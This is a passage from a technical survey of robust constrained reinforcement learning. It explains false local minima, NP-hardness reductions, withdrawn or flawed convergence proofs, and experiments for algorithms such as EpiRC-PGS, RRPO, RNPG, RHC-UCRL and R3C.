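Suppose λ = 1 and the starting policy always uses action 2. Switching to action 1 in A alone lowers the objective by 0.25 and raises the constraint cost by 0.25. Switching in B alone changes neither. Switching in both states lowers the sum of the objective and the constraint cost by 2.25, because under P₁ the agent alternates between A and B and repeatedly takes the free step. Under P₂ it moves to B and stays there, so it incurs the extra constraint cost at most once. The gradient sums the effects of small changes made in one state at a time, and here those effects cancel.

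In this version the gradient is zero at the starting policy, but a small random change could still let descent make progress. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues therefore change the costs slightly in favour of action 2, by an amount δ. For any δ above zero, always using action 2 is a strict local minimum, so descent that starts close enough returns to it. With δ = 0.05, the sum is 19.0 for always using action 2 and 17.1 for always using action 1. Their theorem states a gap of 3γ/(16(1−γ)). The δ in their proof gives only a third of that, but δ = γ/12 gives the stated gap, so the theorem holds. They also show that for some limit d the optimal multiplier is exactly 1, so a Lagrangian method can get stuck at this local minimum even with the optimal multiplier.

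The example depends on the transition probabilities being linked across states. The kernel that makes the objective worst in the two extra states is also the one that lets the agent return to A. If the uncertainty set were the smallest rectangular set containing both kernels, the adversary could block that return, and all four policies would have a sum of 19.25.

### The epigraph form

Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues proposed to avoid adding gradients altogether. Their method uses the epigraph form, a standard device in constrained optimisation that turns the objective into one more constraint. For a trial value y, it asks whether some policy has an objective cost of at most y and also keeps the limit. The problem becomes

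minimise y subject to min_π max( F(π) − y, C(π) − d ) ≤ 0.

The inner minimum falls or stays level as y rises, and it equals zero when y is the best achievable objective cost, so bisection can find that cost. Suppose the limit in the example is d = 9.75. At y = 5 the minimum is 2.25, so no policy achieves 5 and y has to go up. At y = 7.5 the policy that always uses action 1 brings the maximum down to 0, so y can go down. At y = 6.25 the minimum is 1.0, so y goes up again, and the search approaches 7.25. Each round halves the interval, so eight rounds shrink an initial range of 0 to 10 to a width of less than 0.05.

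The method, EpiRC-PGS (Epigraph Robust Constrained Policy Gradient Search), runs descent inside each round. At every step it evaluates the worst cases of the objective and all constraints, picks the one with the largest excess, and takes a small gradient step on that one alone, so it never adds opposing gradients together. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues claimed that this inner problem has no false minima, and therefore that the method finds an ε-optimal policy with about 1/ε⁴ robust evaluations, up to logarithmic factors. It would have been the first algorithm with such a guarantee for RCMDPs. Even if the claim held, the guarantee would be far from practical, because the bound on computing time for a finite list of kernels also grows with the fourteenth power of the effective horizon.

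### The erratum

An erratum at the start of the paper withdraws this guarantee. The error concerns policies where two models tie for the worst case, where a model is a kernel together with one of the cost functions. At a tie, the maximum has a kink, and its subgradients include the gradients of both models and every weighted average of them. The proof showed that each model's own gradient points to an improvement unless the policy is optimal, but it only assumed that the same holds for the averages.

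The erratum gives a counterexample. Let x range from −1 to 1 and let the two gradients be −1 and +1. The product of x and the gradient reaches 1 at x = −1 for the first gradient and at x = 1 for the second. The average of the gradients is 0, so its product with every x is 0. A kink where one model's cost falls as the other's rises can therefore be a local minimum, and it is not guaranteed to be the global minimum.

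Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues presented their proof as a correction of an earlier one by Wang, Ho and Petrik (2023), which had wrongly bounded a positive quantity by a negative one. Both were faulty proofs of the same false statement, and later work relied on it. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) credits the epigraph method with an explicit guarantee and criticises only its bisection, which needs many samples and can fail when the value estimates are noisy.

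The epigraph form is still correct, and so is the bisection if a method other than descent solves the inner problem accurately. If descent gets stuck at a positive value when the true minimum is zero or less, y appears too low, and the bisection discards the half of the interval that contains the answer.

### A trap with three states

Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues showed in 2026 that the claim itself is false, using a problem with no constraints. An agent moves between two resting states, A and B, and a toll state that has a cost of 1. Under kernel P₁, action 1 leads to A from either resting state. Action 2 keeps the agent in B if it is already there, and takes it from A to B through the toll state. Kernel P₂ is the same with A and B swapped. The process starts in A or B with probability 0.45 each and in the toll state with probability 0.1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

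An agent that always uses action 1 incurs the toll only if it starts in the toll state, so its worst-case cost is 0.1. An agent that always uses action 2 also incurs it if it starts in the wrong resting place, so its worst-case cost is 0.1 + 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.505. Policies that randomise between the two actions have a much higher cost, because the agent keeps moving from one resting place to the other and incurs the toll each time it returns.

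| Chance of action 1 in A and B | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.505 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 0.95 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.10 |

If the agent uses the same probabilities in both places, it must choose action 1 about 95 per cent of the time before it does better than at the start. Changing the probabilities in only one place does not help either. Raising the chance of action 1 in A by a small amount x lowers the cost under P₁ by about 0.04x but raises it under P₂ by about 7.3x.

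Gradient descent from the policy that always uses action 2 therefore makes almost no progress. A step along the gradient under P₁ may make action 1 slightly more likely in A. P₂ then becomes the worst kernel, and a step along its gradient undoes that change and makes a similar one in B. P₁ is then the worst kernel again. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently small step size η, the action probabilities always stay within 3η of their starting values. The cost stays near 0.505, although 0.1 is attainable.

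Li (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, had already found strict local minima of this kind with two kernels. Li also proved that finding the exact optimum for two kernels is NP-hard, although evaluating a policy takes only two ordinary calculations.

Li's proof encodes the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. The agent goes left or right once for each number. Going left adds that number to the cost under P₁, and going right adds it to the cost under P₂. The worst-case cost is the larger of the two sums, which equals half the total only if an equal split exists. An agent that tossed a coin at every stage would also have a worst-case cost of half the total, so Li adds a second choice to each stage, with a penalty that is zero only if the agent randomises neither choice. Near-equal splits are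 easy to compute, so the proof doesn't show whether a good approximate policy is also hard to find.

### Encoding logic puzzles as robust policies

Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues prove that approximation can be hard too. They start from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem that asks whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables satisfies every clause. Each clause has three parts, as in "x is true, or y is false, or z is true".

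For a finite list of kernels, the reduction uses one kernel per clause:

1. The kernel sends the agent from the starting state to the state for its clause.
2. The agent picks one of the clause's three variables and moves to the state for that variable.
3. There it answers "true" or "false". An answer that satisfies the clause ends all costs, and a wrong one costs 1 per step for ever.

A stationary policy must assign x the same truth value whichever clause the agent came from, so its choices define a truth assignment. If that assignment satisfies the formula, and in each clause the agent picks a variable whose value makes the clause true, the worst-case cost is zero.

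Rounding each variable to its more likely answer turns any policy into an assignment. If no assignment satisfies the formula, some clause fails on all three of its variables. Under that clause's kernel, the agent answers wrongly at least half the time, whichever variable it picks. The worst-case cost is therefore at least 0.5γ³/(1−γ), which is 48.5 at γ = 0.99, on a scale from 0 to 100. An efficient algorithm that always came within 48 of the best cost would solve 3-SAT efficiently, which is impossible unless P = NP.

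These kernels do not form a rectangular set, because each one fixes both the first move and the meaning of the later answers. To cover RCMDPs with sa-rectangular sets, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues move the meaning of the answers into the costs. The transitions are now certain except for the first step, where the adversary chooses which clause the agent must face. Each clause m has its own constraint cost:

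- In clause m's own state, the cost is 1/(2−γ).
- In the states for its three variables, the cost is 1/(2−γ) per step for an answer that satisfies the clause and 1 per step for one that does not.
- Everywhere else, the cost is zero.

Because the state for clause m itself incurs cost m, an adversary who maximises that cost always sends the agent to clause m. The worst-case value of cost m is therefore at least γ/((2−γ)(1−γ)), with equality only if the policy is certain to satisfy the clause. If every constraint has this number as its limit, a feasible policy exists exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. The reduction does not use the objective, so even deciding whether any robustly feasible policy exists is NP-hard.

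At γ = 0.99, the limit is 98.02. If the formula has no satisfying assignment, every policy exceeds some limit by at least γ²/(2(2−γ)), which is 0.485. The theorem therefore rules out efficient algorithms accurate to about half a per cent of the limit, but not coarser ones, which may be enough for an engineer who can accept a cost of 100 where the specification says 98. This result is much weaker than the one for finite lists of kernels, where the corresponding figure is 48.5.

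### How many constraints the proof needs

The reduction uses one constraint per clause, so a formula with 400 clauses becomes an RCMDP with 400 cost limits. Practical problems usually have only a few cost limits, and Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues do not analyze the case where this number is small and fixed.

With a single constraint and one of the usual sa-rectangular sets, feasibility is easy to decide by minimising the worst-case cost and comparing the result with d. This minimisation is a robust decision process without constraints, which dynamic programming solves. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* proves a strongly polynomial bound for policy iteration on sets defined by the 1-norm or the maximum norm, meaning that the bound on the number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the input numbers have.

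Finding the best policy under one limit involves two worst cases, one for the objective and one for the constraint. Neither hardness proof covers this case for rectangular sets, because Li's two kernels differ in many states at once and the 3-SAT reduction needs many costs. These results therefore do not settle the complexity of the most common practical problem, which has one objective and one limit over an sa-rectangular set. Rectangularity alone is no reason to expect an efficient algorithm, though. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that minimising worst-case regret, which compares a policy's total with those of alternatives, is NP-hard even for sa-rectangular sets.

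The proofs also depend on the restriction to stationary policies. If the agent could remember which clause it came from, it could tailor its answer to that clause, and every instance in both 3-SAT reductions would become trivial. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) shows that in RCMDPs with fixed-length episodes, the best policy may depend on the past. It also shows that adding the remaining budget to the state is enough to recover that policy, though this enlarges the state space. The theorems of Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues do not establish how hard the search is among policies with memory.

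### When descent does work

False minima appear when improving the policy requires conflicting changes under different worst-case models. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues give two conditions that prevent this conflict. If the initial distribution covers every state and either condition holds for every policy, descent finds an ε-optimal policy in about 1/ε⁴ steps, the rate claimed for the general case in the withdrawn result.

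The epigraph method remains sound when each policy has only one worst-case kernel, even if several cost functions tie under it. Ordinary CMDPs meet this condition because they have only one kernel. For a finite list of kernels, Li proves that the condition forces every policy to have the same worst kernel, so the robust problem reduces to an ordinary one. This is because any policy can be changed gradually into any other, and the worst kernel cannot switch along the way without a tie.

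An action value is the expected cost of taking a given action in a given state and following the policy afterwards. A robust action-value function exists when one of the policy's worst-case models has action values at least as high as those of all the others, for every state and action. A change that improves the policy under this model then improves it under the other worst-case models too. Sa-rectangular sets meet this condition when there is a single cost, and so do r-rectangular sets if the cost depends only on the current state and action.

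A cost limit usually breaks both conditions. The epigraph method minimises the largest of several excesses, and the largest are normally tied at the solution. When y has its optimal value and the limit is binding, the objective's excess and the constraint's excess are both zero. Each typically has its own worst kernel, so the worst-case kernel is not unique. An action may have a low value for the objective and a high value for the constraint, so neither set of action values is higher throughout. Both conditions then fail at the policy the algorithm is meant to find. The contamination set with a suitable failed state is an exception, because one kernel is the worst for everything.

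Penalising the adversary for departing from the nominal model can make the worst kernel unique for each cost, but it does not help when two costs tie and have different worst kernels. It also weakens the guarantee, because the penalised cost is lower than the true worst-case cost over the same set. A policy could therefore keep the penalised cost within the limit while the true worst-case cost exceeds it.

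A problem can violate both conditions and still have no false minima. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues give a two-state example with an s-rectangular set. They conjecture that s-rectangular problems with a single cost never have false minima, and Li sketches an argument for the case of convex sets, but the question is open.

### What hardness means for a particular problem

NP-hardness concerns a problem's worst instances, so finding a safe policy for a given drone or network may still be easy, just as software routinely solves many large 3-SAT formulas that arise in engineering. The hard RCMDPs above also look unlike most control problems, because they have one limit for every clause and their first step decides everything.

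Experiments by Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues are some evidence that small random problems are manageable. They tested EpiRC-PGS on randomly generated environments with five constraints in three settings: a list of five kernels, a KL set, and a single kernel. The robust environments had at most seven states. Averaged over ten random seeds, the method quickly reached feasible policies with a low objective cost in all three settings. A Lagrangian method found no feasible policy with the KL set, and a variant that averaged its action probabilities over rounds found none with the list of kernels.

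The erratum does not affect these measurements, but they support a weaker conclusion than the one the paper drew. In the setting with one kernel, a linear program gave the true optimum, and EpiRC-PGS came close to it. The robust settings had no known optimum for comparison, so the policies EpiRC-PGS found there could still be local minima, even though they did better than those from the competing methods.

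Although finding a safe policy is hard, robust evaluation can check each limit separately for any policy an algorithm returns, provided the uncertainty set is rectangular. The check is valid however the algorithm found the policy. If the algorithm finds no feasible policy, the user learns little, because one may still exist beyond a hill like the one in the toll example. Restarting the search from other policies may help, but it isn't guaranteed to.

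For sa-rectangular sets, a partial test for infeasibility is available. Choose non-negative weights wₙ and combine the constraint costs into one. Every robustly feasible policy keeps this combined cost within the weighted sum of the limits. If

min_π max_{P∈U} Σ wₙ Cₙ(π,P) > Σ wₙ dₙ,

then no feasible policy exists. The left side is an ordinary robust problem with a single cost, which dynamic programming can solve. The test can miss infeasible problems, since the weighted sum may stay within bounds even though every policy breaks one limit or another.

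The theorems also give readers a way to check new algorithms. An algorithm that efficiently found ε-optimal stationary policies for every RCMDP with an sa-rectangular set, any number of constraints and any ε would prove that P = NP. A sound guarantee must therefore include a further assumption or an error that does not vanish. For example, *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* proves convergence only up to a constant error, which is smaller for smaller uncertainty sets but does not shrink with more computation.

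## Algorithms that switch between the objective and the violated constraint

The duality gap arises because a Lagrangian adds worst-case reward to worst-case cost, although the two may come from different kernels. An algorithm can avoid the sum by working on one quantity at a time. It changes the policy to raise the worst-case reward while every worst-case cost is within its limit, and to lower a worst-case cost when that cost exceeds its limit. The algorithm has no multiplier to learn, and each step needs only the worst kernel for one quantity. Xu, Liang and Lan introduced this scheme for ordinary CMDPs in 2021 as constraint-rectified policy optimisation (CRPO).

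In the earlier machine example, the machine must spend a discounted time of at least 0.10 in service. The best stationary policy requests service with probability 0.421, but plain primal-dual steps cannot settle there. A switching algorithm instead raises this probability whenever the worst-case service time is below 0.10, and otherwise lowers it to earn more reward. It therefore approaches 0.421 from either side and then oscillates around it, within a distance set by the step size.

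Switching does not remove false local minima. With a single limit and an sa-rectangular set, the worst-case cost has no false minima, so small steps that lower it lead to a feasible policy if one exists and the initial distribution covers every state. With several limits, lowering one cost can raise another, and the algorithm may go back and forth between them, as gradient descent did in the toll example. Two papers from 2025 nevertheless give convergence guarantees for switching methods, so their assumptions have to be compared with those of the 2026 hardness theorem.

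### Rectified Robust Policy Optimization

CRPO oscillates near a limit and keeps no record of the best feasible policy it has found. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* (RRPO) adds a target d₀ for the worst-case reward and treats it as one more constraint. Each round evaluates the policy's worst-case reward and costs, and then does one of three things, where δ is a tolerance:

- If no cost exceeds its limit by more than δ and the reward is at least d₀ − δ, the algorithm records the policy and sets d₀ to its reward.
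- If some cost exceeds its limit by more than δ, the algorithm takes a step that lowers that cost.
- If only the reward falls short, the algorithm takes a step that raises it.

At the end, the algorithm returns the recorded policy with the highest worst-case reward. In the first case, the printed pseudocode changes only the target. If run as written, it would accept the same policy in every later round and never improve it, so a working version must also take a reward step in that case, as CRPO does.

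Each step is a natural policy gradient update, which measures a change in the policy by how much the action probabilities change. To lower cost i, it sets

π_new(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) exp( −η Qᵢ(s,a) / (1−γ) ),

where Qᵢ(s,a) is the worst-case cost of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, and η is a step size. A reward step has a plus sign and uses the worst-case reward. Suppose going fast has a worst-case cost 5 units higher than going slow, and η/(1−γ) is 0.1. The odds of going fast then shrink by a factor of e^(−0.5), and a probability of 0.50 falls to 0.38.

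### An error that more computation does not remove

The convergence theorem for RRPO depends on the diameter of the uncertainty set, which is the largest total-variation distance between any two kernels in the set at any state and action. The diameter is written c here and is distinct from the step cost. After T rounds, the worst-case reward is within O(1/√T) + O(c) of the best feasible value, and each cost exceeds its limit by at most a tolerance of the same form. The 1/√T term falls to ε after about 1/ε² rounds, but the O(c) term does not shrink with more rounds, so the theorem still allows a reward gap and cost violations of order c.

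The first submitted version had no such term. An OpenReview discussion with comments from Arnob Ghosh and Toshinori Kitamura exposed a mistake in the proof, which had bounded the advantage function incorrectly where it is negative. (An action's advantage is how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour in that state.) The corrected paper still describes RRPO as faster than the epigraph method, up to the constant error, but the 1/ε⁴ guarantee it uses for comparison has since been withdrawn.

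An error of order c is a weak guarantee, because ordinary training on the nominal model achieves it too. By the simulation bound from the first section, when γ = 0.99 and c = 0.001, no policy's reward or cost differs by more than 9.0 between two kernels in the uncertainty set. If the nominal kernel is in the set, the best policy for the nominal CMDP therefore exceeds the cost limit by at most 9.0 in the worst case. Its worst-case reward is at most 9.0 below the robust optimum, because the robust policy is also feasible under the nominal model and earns no more there than the nominal policy does. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* notes that non-robust CRPO should have a bound with the same kind of constant. The theorem thus gives no reason to prefer robust training unless RRPO's constant is smaller, so the case for RRPO depends on its experiments.

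RRPO's guarantee is consistent with the hardness theorem. In the instances of Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, the adversary can send the agent to any clause with certainty, so c = 1 and an error of order c can cover the whole gap between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. Their construction can be changed slightly so that the adversary chooses the clause only with probability c and the process otherwise moves to a state without costs. The diameter is then c, and the gap shrinks in proportion, to 0.485c at γ = 0.99. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a smaller violation for every such problem, so some error of order c is unavoidable. For small c, nominal training guarantees a violation of at most about 9,900c. A better algorithm could have a guarantee anywhere between these two widely separated figures, and RRPO's theorem does not show where RRPO falls in that range.

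### What the RRPO experiments show

The main test uses a 4-by-6 grid with a short path to the target past some obstacles and a longer path that avoids them. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the target, −1 for hitting an obstacle and −0.1 for any other move. Hitting an obstacle or the outer boundary also incurs a cost of 1, and the limit on expected discounted cost is 0.2, or roughly one collision in every five runs. Every move goes where the agent intends during training, but the floor is slippery during testing, so each move may go astray.

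CRPO learned the short path, which can break the limit on a slippery floor, while RRPO learned the longer one. Both used γ = 0.99, and RRPO trained with a 2-norm uncertainty set. The nominal model is deterministic, so nearly all its transition probabilities are zero, and the simple correction for p-norm sets then overstates the worst-case cost. RRPO may have taken the longer path partly because this overestimate made it more cautious than necessary.

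In the mountain-car task, an underpowered car has to climb a hill. It receives a reward of -1 per step until it reaches the goal, and each step at a speed above 0.06 incurs a cost of 1. Gravity was set to 0.0025 in training and 0.003, or 20 per cent higher, in the test. Both methods reached the goal under the training setting, and RRPO had a much lower cost than the other method under the higher gravity. These results, which the paper presents as curves, compare two methods at one altered setting, which need not be the worst case in the uncertainty set.

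A third test used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with a limit on energy use. A robust policy gradient without constraints scored highest but exceeded the limit. RRPO stayed within the limit and outscored a robust primal-dual method. The researchers also ran CRPO with robust values, to isolate the effect of recording the best policy. The reward of CRPO's final policy varied much more than RRPO's, partly because CRPO picks that policy at random from those it has visited.

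### Robust Natural Policy Gradient

Ganguly and colleagues reach a similar switching rule from a single formula. They write the objective as a cost F to minimise, and their method, Robust Natural Policy Gradient (RNPG), looks for the policy that solves

min_π max{ F(π)/λ, maxₙ [ Cₙ(π) − dₙ ] }.

F and each Cₙ are worst-case values, and λ is a large fixed number rather than a learned multiplier. In each round, the algorithm finds the larger of the two terms and lowers it with the same kind of exponential update as RRPO. For example, with λ = 50 and F = 40, it works on the objective until some cost is 0.8 over its limit, and then on that cost.

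The solution to this problem may slightly exceed a cost limit. The maximum equals F(π*)/λ at the best feasible policy, π*, so the solution's violation cannot be larger than that. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 50, the violation is at most 2, because F is at most 100. A larger λ reduces the violation but also gives the objective less weight, which makes the required accuracy harder to reach.

To remove the violation, Ganguly and colleagues tighten every limit by a margin ξ and set λ = 2/((1−γ)ξ) for margins up to 1. With γ = 0.99 and ξ = 1, λ is 200 and F/λ is at most 0.5, so the algorithm starts to lower a cost while that cost is still at least 0.5 below its original limit. By the theorem, after about 1/(ε²ξ²) rounds RNPG has found a policy that breaks no limit and is within ε of the best objective. Halving the margin quadruples the number of rounds. Ganguly and colleagues give the 1/ε² rate in their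 conference abstract without mentioning the conditions.

One condition is that the *optimal* policy leaves a margin of ξ below every limit. This is much stronger than Slater's condition, which only requires some policy to leave a margin. If the optimal policy has this margin, small changes to it remain feasible, so none of them can improve the objective. The policy is then a local optimum of the problem without limits. It is also a global optimum if the uncertainty set is sa-rectangular and the initial distribution covers every state. In that case, the limits don't worsen the best achievable objective, though they may still rule out some policies that achieve it.

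The condition fails in the example of going fast or slow with a hazard between 0.001 and 0.003, where the best policy uses the full budget of 10. The theorem is more useful when read as a comparison between RNPG's policy and the best policy under the tightened limits. With ξ = 1, the tightened limits lower the best policy's chance of going fast from 0.374 to 0.333 and its worst-case reward from 33.7 to 30.3. The ε in the theorem does not include this loss of reward.

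If ξ is unknown or zero, Ganguly and colleagues set λ = 2/((1−γ)ε). The guarantee then holds after about 1/ε⁴ rounds and allows a violation of up to ε.

### Running times against bisection

RNPG avoids the bisection of the epigraph method, EpiRC-PGS. Ganguly and colleagues timed both on four small tasks, in seconds:

| Task | RNPG | EpiRC-PGS, γ = 0.9 | EpiRC-PGS, γ = 0.99 | EpiRC-PGS, γ = 0.995 |
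|---|---|---|---|---|
| River swim | 48.6 | 190.5 | 228.7 | 290.2 |
| Random process (Garnet) | 78.4 | 290.2 | 316.2 | 453.1 |
| Modified frozen lake | 160.3 | 453.7 | 561.5 | 620.1 |
| Garbage collector | 177.1 | 344.9 | 400.1 | 489.5 |

RNPG took between a sixth and a half of the time EpiRC-PGS took. EpiRC-PGS ran ten rounds of bisection with 100 policy steps each, so the figures partly reflect those settings. They do not measure how long each method needs to reach a given accuracy.

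Policy quality is the more important comparison. In the river task, a swimmer moves between six islands and earns a reward only at the two banks, with danger increasing towards the right bank. RNPG found a policy within the cost limit, but EpiRC-PGS did not. On the random process, with 15 states and 20 actions, RNPG met its limit and earned more reward than EpiRC-PGS. A variant that measured step size by squared distance was also faster than EpiRC-PGS but sometimes broke the limit in the river task. This suggests that most of the speedup comes from dropping the bisection, and that the exponential update helps with stability.

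All these runs used λ = 50 and no margin ξ, so the theorem that guarantees exact feasibility does not cover them. They are evidence that the switching rule works on small problems even without that guarantee.

### Does the RNPG guarantee conflict with the hardness theorem?

Unlike RRPO's theorem, RNPG's has no constant error, so if P ≠ NP, its other assumptions must exclude the hard instances. Ghosh co-wrote both the RNPG paper and the hardness paper, but the hardness paper does not discuss RNPG. The assumptions can still be checked one at a time.

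The problem remains hard even when some policy is guaranteed to meet every limit with a margin. The reduction from 3-SAT has a constant objective, so every feasible policy is optimal. If the formula is unsatisfiable, every policy exceeds some limit by a known amount. When all the limits are raised by half that amount, a satisfiable formula has a policy that meets them with a margin, while an unsatisfiable one still has no feasible policy.

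Another assumption, introduced earlier for robust evaluation, is that γp(s′|s,a) ≤ βp̂(s′|s,a) for some β < 1 and every kernel p in the set. The published hard instances violate it. Their adversary can pick any one of M clauses with certainty, so the condition would require every clause to have a nominal probability above γ. At γ = 0.4, there could be at most two clauses, and a formula that small is easy to solve.

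A modified instance avoids this by replacing the single choice among M clauses with a series of two-way choices, so that 1,024 clauses need ten steps. Each branch has probability ½ under the nominal model, and the adversary may choose either with certainty. The condition becomes γ ≤ β/2. At γ = 0.4, β = 0.8 satisfies it, and for any γ below ½, some β below 1 does.

Discounting over the extra steps shrinks the costs only moderately. Each doubling of the number of clauses multiplies both the limits and the unavoidable excess by 0.4, so the excess remains 12 per cent of the limit. The theorem's bound on the number of RNPG rounds grows about twelvefold per doubling, which is polynomial. If the theorem held under these two assumptions alone, RNPG would solve 3-SAT efficiently, and P would equal NP.

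The revised version of the RNPG paper adds a third assumption, that a single policy solves the minimisation problem from every starting state. The hard instances do not satisfy it. Suppose one clause needs x to be true and another needs it to be false. An agent that starts in the state for x does best by choosing true and false with equal probability, because this minimises the larger of the two clause costs, but an agent that starts at the beginning must commit to one value if the clauses depend on x. A single policy can be best from all states only if every clause contains a variable that is either always negated or never negated in the formula, and such formulas are trivial to satisfy. The third assumption therefore removes the conflict with the hardness theorem.

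It also excludes many ordinary problems, including some without any model uncertainty. Suppose a job begins with an inspection that has an expected cost of 6, after which the agent can work fast at a cost of 10 or slowly at no cost. Under a limit of 10, an agent that starts before the inspection can work fast with probability at most 0.4, while one that starts after it can always work fast. No single policy is best from both starting points, because the limit after the inspection is still 10, whatever the inspection cost. Ganguly and colleagues list relaxing the assumption as future work and point out that work on unconstrained problems makes a similar one. In unconstrained problems, however, dynamic programming normally finds a policy that is best from every starting point.

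Even with this assumption, the printed proof has a gap. One step requires that the cost being lowered is at least as high under the current policy as under the best policy in every state. The assumption guarantees this only for the largest excess in each state, which may belong to a different cost. Suppose that in some state the current policy exceeds two limits by 1 and 5, while the best policy exceeds both by 3. The best policy has the smaller maximum excess but a higher first cost, so the requirement fails if the algorithm is lowering that cost. The mistake resembles the one that forced the correction to RRPO, since both proofs apply a bound to quantities that may have the wrong sign. The theorem may still be true, but the 1/ε² rate should count as unproved until someone repairs this step.

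### Learning from samples, and what it assumes about exploration

The counts above are numbers of rounds, and each round requires robust evaluations. With the evaluation methods described earlier, RRPO needs about 1/ε⁴ samples in total, and its constant error remains. RNPG needs the same order of samples if the margin is known. Without a margin, its proof requires the combined quantity to be accurate to order ε², so each round takes about 1/ε⁴ samples and the total is about 1/ε⁸, as in the robust primal-dual method of Wang, Miao and Zou.

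These totals also assume that the data cover the relevant states. RRPO requires a minimum probability of visiting each state. Starting runs from a uniformly random state meets this requirement, but the guaranteed probability is only (1−γ)/n for n states, or 1 in 100,000 with 1,000 states and γ = 0.99. Random starts also change what the limit means, because it applies to the average cost over the initial distribution. A policy can meet the limit on average over all 1,000 states but exceed it from the state where the real system starts, so the final check must use the real initial distribution.

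RNPG relies on its ratio condition instead, which makes simulator data informative about the worst case but rules out failures that the simulator omits.

In *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026) drop the nominal model and learn the dynamics over a series of episodes. The next state depends on the agent's action, an adversary's action and random noise through an unknown function f. Their example is a car merging into a busy lane, where other drivers may speed up or block it. Such an adversary is close to an uncertainty set, although they present it as an alternative. If the adversary may choose any action in each state, its stationary policies generate an s-rectangular set of kernels. The main differences are that physical actions, rather than a radius, define the set and that the learner has to discover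 it.

RHC-UCRL scores a policy by its reward minus λ times any excess over the cost limit, under the adversary that makes this score lowest. A robustly feasible policy stays within the limit under every adversary, so its score is its worst-case reward. This avoids the mismatch in the Lagrangian, which counts a cost below the limit as a bonus. If an episode has H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, a policy that exceeds the limit by more than H/λ under some adversary scores below zero, and so below every robustly feasible policy.

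After each episode, the algorithm fits a model with a confidence band around each predicted next state. It chooses the agent's policy as if the true dynamics were the most favourable in the band, and the adversary's policy as if they were the least favourable. Favourable assumptions draw the agent towards poorly known states, where new data narrow the band. This optimism replaces the minimum visit probability as the source of exploration. It can also lead the agent to try an unsafe policy that the data have not yet shown to be unsafe.

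The guarantee therefore bounds the total harm and does not prevent it. Regret is the sum over episodes of the shortfall in worst-case reward, compared with the best policy. Total violation is the sum of all excesses over the limit against the adversaries actually played, and safe episodes do not cancel unsafe ones. Both sums grow more slowly than the number of episodes T when the dynamics are easy enough to learn, so their averages per episode tend to zero. The bounds have the form

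β_T^H · C^H · H^1.5 · √(T Γ_T),

times a constant. Here β_T sets the width of the confidence band, Γ_T measures how hard the dynamics are to learn, and C depends on how sharply the dynamics, the confidence band and both policies respond to a change in state.

The factor C^H makes the bound useless for long episodes. If the dynamics and both policies change by at most one unit per unit of change in their inputs, C is at least 3.46, and C^H exceeds 60 billion for an episode of just 20 steps. Even ignoring the other factors, the bound would be non-trivial only after more than 10²¹ episodes. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh note that the unconstrained method they build on has the same exponential dependence on episode length.

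The theorem also assumes that the reward and cost functions are known, that the confidence band contains the true dynamics with high probability, and that dynamics and policies vary smoothly with the state. If the band is too narrow, the agent can miss a danger it has never encountered, and more episodes may not correct the mistake.

In their experiments, Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh let an adversary disturb the velocities of a cart balancing a pole. RHC-UCRL approached the maximum reward of 500 after about 4,000 episodes and kept the cost below its limit of 30. The unconstrained method earned slightly less and persistently exceeded the limit after about 1,000 episodes. On a pendulum task, the unconstrained method earned more but exceeded the limit throughout, while RHC-UCRL stayed within it. The penalty worked in both tests, but the only competing method ignored the limit. The cart task also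 allows only two actions, so a policy that uses both must jump between them, which violates the smoothness assumption.

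## Training neural-network policies against perturbed dynamics

Most of the guarantees so far assume a table of values, which is impossible for a walking robot with continuous joint angles and velocities. Engineers instead use a policy network to turn the state into an action, and critic networks to estimate the future reward and the future cost. Training a cost critic to estimate the worst-case cost requires the worst next-state distribution in the uncertainty set. A physics simulator returns only one next state per call, without the alternatives or their probabilities, so most of the formulas for ball-shaped uncertainty sets lack the inputs they require.

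Researchers therefore replace the uncertainty set with something they can compute. They simulate a few copies of the robot with altered physics, train a second network as an adversary, perturb the next state, or measure how much the models in an ensemble disagree. The theorems that accompany these methods usually apply to idealised versions, so the evidence for the versions researchers actually run comes mainly from experiments.

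### Three altered simulators

In 2020 Mankowitz and colleagues knew of no earlier study of how model error affects an agent's ability to keep its constraints, so they first measured this effect. They trained an ordinary constrained agent on ten simulated tasks, which involved a cart with a pole, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot, until it met its limits on average. They then froze the policy and changed physical properties such as the pole's length or mass and the length of a limb. In the examples they plot, the return fell and the cost rose further above its limit as the changed property moved away from its training value.

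Their remedy is R3C (robust return, robust constraint), which makes both reward and cost robust. It uses the nominal simulator and three altered copies. At each step:

1. The agent acts in the nominal simulator, which moves on to its next state.
2. Each altered copy computes where the same action would have led from the same state.
3. The reward critic learns from the next state with the lowest estimated future reward, and the cost critic from the one with the highest estimated future cost.

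A Lagrange multiplier then rises or falls with the estimated worst-case cost. R3C picks the worst of the three simulators again at every step, so it also guards against dynamics that switch between them, such as a pole that is long in one state and short in the next. The uncertainty set is therefore in effect the smallest sa-rectangular set that contains the simulators.

For a finite set of states, a fixed policy and a fixed multiplier, Mankowitz and colleagues prove that repeated updates of the two value functions converge. The proof applies the contraction argument for robust evaluation separately to the reward and the cost. It does not cover neural networks or a changing policy or multiplier, and the Lagrangian can have a duality gap.

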